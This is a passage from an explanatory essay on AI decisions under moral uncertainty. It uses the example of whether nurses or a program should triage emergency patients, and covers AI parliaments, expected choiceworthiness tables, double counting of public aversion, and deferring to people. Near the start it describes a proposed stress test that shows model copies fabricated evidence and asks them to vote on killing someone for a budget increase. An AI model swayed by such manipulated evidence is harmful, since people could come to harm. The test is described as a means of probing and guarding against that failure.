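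They also propose an AI parliament, a group of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. This could help because an argument that persuades one member may not persuade the others. To test the idea, they suggest setting up three copies of a language model as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the copies fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes no.

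Three copies of one model may share blind spots even in different roles, so developers would do better to use systems with different training. The parliament also relies on inaction being safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that inaction is often unsafe in combat or on a motorway, and this is also true in triage. If the members can't agree on whether to adopt a better program, the hospital keeps its present system and more patients die.

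Anthropic is similarly cautious in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, like unsettled scientific ones, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should suspect the reasoning, however convincing it seems. These are basic values, such as opposition to murder and lying, so this gives little guidance on the disputed aversion to machine deciders. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on how a model should discuss contested moral questions. The model should generally describe the main views fairly without pushing its own.

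### Weighing a possible wrong against lives

The hospital has to decide whether nurses or a program should set the order in which emergency patients are treated. Suppose the program would save 3 more lives per 1,000 patients than the nurses do. Suppose also that nobody is sure whether having a human decide matters in itself, apart from its effect on health.

One way to decide is to compare the options' expected choiceworthiness, which is each option's moral value averaged over rival moral views, weighted by how probable each view is. Robinson gives the example of Emma and Fred, who disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. Suppose the probability that they must is 0.5. If breaking that duty would be very bad, and giving unnecessarily only mildly bad, they should give the money to be safe.

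For the hospital, take the probability of 0.56 from the earlier calculation about whether HealthComp would wrong Jason. This is generous, because the case for a human decision is weaker in triage than in a risky operation on a child. Let V be the value of having nurses decide for 1,000 patients, if a human decision does matter in itself, measured in lives. Compared with a hospital where nurses decide and their deciding has no value in itself, the two options are worth:

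- program: 3
- nurses: 0.56 × V + 0.44 × 0 = 0.56V

The nurses should decide only if 0.56V is more than 3, which means V must be more than about 5.4 lives per 1,000 patients.

Losing 5.4 lives per 1,000 patients is the same as a 1 in 187 chance of death for each patient, which is easier to have an opinion about. Even people certain that a human decision matters in itself can ask whether they would accept an extra 1 in 187 risk of dying to have a nurse rather than a program decide how long they wait. Few would probably say yes, though more might if the decision were whether to send them to prison for life.

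The answer changes with the probability. The middle rows of the table use the probabilities from the earlier discussion of how far a debunking argument succeeds.

| Probability that a human decision matters in itself | Value it must have, in lives per 1,000 | Equivalent risk for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 1 in 333 |
| 0.81 | 3.7 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.56 | 5.4 | 1 in 187 |
| 0.39 | 7.7 | 1 in 130 |
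| 0.30 | 10.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.10 | 30.0 | 1 in 33 |

Someone who thinks a human decision is worth at most 2 lives per 1,000 should choose the program whatever the probability, and needn't settle the debate about debunking. For someone who puts the value at 6, that debate can change the choice. The nurses should decide if the probability is 0.56, but the program should if a debunking argument lowers it to 0.39.

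The value of a human decision is also uncertain. Suppose that if it matters, it is equally likely to be worth 1 life or 12. The average is 6.5, and 0.56 × 6.5 is 3.64, so the nurses should decide. That result depends almost entirely on the higher figure, so the hospital should carefully examine whatever reasons support that figure.

The method breaks down in extreme cases. Some people may hold that a machine must never make such decisions, however many lives it would save. V would then have no limit, and even a 1% chance that they are right would outweigh any number of deaths. A rival view that forbids any avoidable death would count just as heavily on the other side, and the calculation would give no answer. To use the method, the hospital has to limit how much can be at stake under each view, and choosing that limit is itself a moral judgment.

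An alternative is to follow whichever view is most probable, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. This rule avoids having to measure the value of a human decision in lives. But if the view that favors the nurses has a probability of 0.56, the rule would have them decide even if 300 more patients per 1,000 died as a result. If the probability were 0.49, it would choose the program to save a single life. Dale and Saad consider such insensitivity to the stakes a serious problem. Expected choiceworthiness at least requires people to state how much they value a human decision.

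### Counting an aversion twice

The public's aversion has already raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. If the hospital then gives extra weight to the nurses because the public prefers them, it may be counting that aversion twice.

Robinson's account of moral disagreement helps explain why it is a mistake to count a moral claim as a preference as well. An AI system can treat people's moral views as evidence about what is right, much as it would treat two people's beliefs about whether a cinema is open. Or it can look for a fair compromise, as it would if one person wanted to go skiing and the other snorkelling. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* draws a related distinction between combining moral considerations and combining different people's preferences. Someone who says that a program shouldn't decide is usually making a claim about what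 is right, so recording it as a preference too counts that person's view twice.

Emma and Fred both want to go on holiday only if it is morally permissible. Similarly, many people may want nurses to decide only because they think it would be wrong for a program to do it. If it isn't wrong, that reason for wanting nurses disappears, so the calculation should give it no value.

Some patients would be distressed even if they were convinced that the program wronged nobody. Their distress is a separate harm, and the hospital should count it. To estimate it, the hospital could ask patients whether they would still want a nurse if convinced of this, though people find such questions hard to answer.

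The difference can decide the case. Suppose a human decision is worth 4 lives per 1,000 if it matters in itself:

| What the hospital counts | Value of nurses deciding | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| The aversion as evidence | 0.56 × 4 = 2.24 | 3 |
| The same, plus distress that would remain anyway, worth 0.2 | 2.44 | 3 |
| The same aversion as evidence and as a preference worth 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

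Only the last row favours the nurses, and it does so by counting one moral opinion twice.

Refusals can also lead to double counting. If some patients would leave the hospital rather than let a program decide, more of them will die. But the figure of 3 lives may already account for those deaths, in which case the hospital shouldn't subtract them again. Double counting can also be harder to spot, as when a language model that learned to dislike machine deciders from human raters offers its own opinion as support for a survey of people like those raters.

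None of this is an argument against following public opinion on the grounds that the public has a right to a say. A democratic hospital board might let patients vote on who should decide, for example. But the board would have to justify the vote separately, and it shouldn't present the result as a discovery about what is right.

### Asking, deferring and keeping the choice open

An AI system that can't tell what people value can ask them, but first it has to recognise that the choice is hard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concerns choices in which the options are incommensurable, meaning that no exact exchange rate exists between the values at stake. The triage calculation assumed such a rate when it measured the value of a human decision in lives. If there isn't one, a system that calculates an answer anyway will be confident where human experts would call the choice hard. The language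 models that almost never chose the coin flip in the kidney cases seem to have this fault.

Finding out more can be worth a good deal. Suppose a human decision would be worth 6 lives per 1,000 if it mattered in itself. With a probability of 0.56, the hospital should choose the nurses, at an expected value of 3.36. If it could somehow learn the truth first, it would choose the nurses when a human decision mattered and the program when it didn't:

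0.56 × 6 + 0.44 × 3 = 4.68

Knowing the truth would therefore be worth 1.32 lives per 1,000 patients. That is an upper limit, because no survey or seminar will settle the question completely. But it is large enough to justify spending some time and money on asking patients what they object to and testing whether they still object when better informed.

The system also has to ask the right people at the right time. It makes sense to ask patients and staff about the general policy beforehand, and to interrupt a nurse only when a case is both serious and unusual. There is no time to consult a patient who is having a heart attack, and asking a nurse to approve every place in the queue would lose much of the time the system was supposed to save. Patients with minor injuries can choose whether a nurse should assess them.

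Deferring to a person doesn't always protect the value at stake. If the program refers every patient with a strong accent to a nurse because it is unsure how to treat them, those patients will wait longer, which is the bias the hospital wanted to remove. The hospital should check how often the program makes mistakes and who waits longer when it defers.

Because some mistakes about values will get through, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that designers should aim to make the remaining risk limited, justified and open to revision. They compare this to building a playground, where children will fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and puts soft ground underneath. In the emergency department, the equivalent might be to start with patients who can safely wait, let any nurse move a patient up the queue immediately, and set a date for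 reviewing the arrangement.

Patients die under both policies, and those deaths can't be reversed even if the policy is. If the figures are right, leaving the nurses in charge for another year to deliberate would lead to 3 more deaths per 1,000 patients than using the program. Handing everything to the program has a different risk, because after a few years no nurse may remember how to do the job. The hospital could let nurses run one shift in ten, which would keep them in practice and let the hospital continue comparing them with the program. This would lead to about 0.3 additional deaths per 1,000 patients across the hospital, but the hospital could still reverse its decision.
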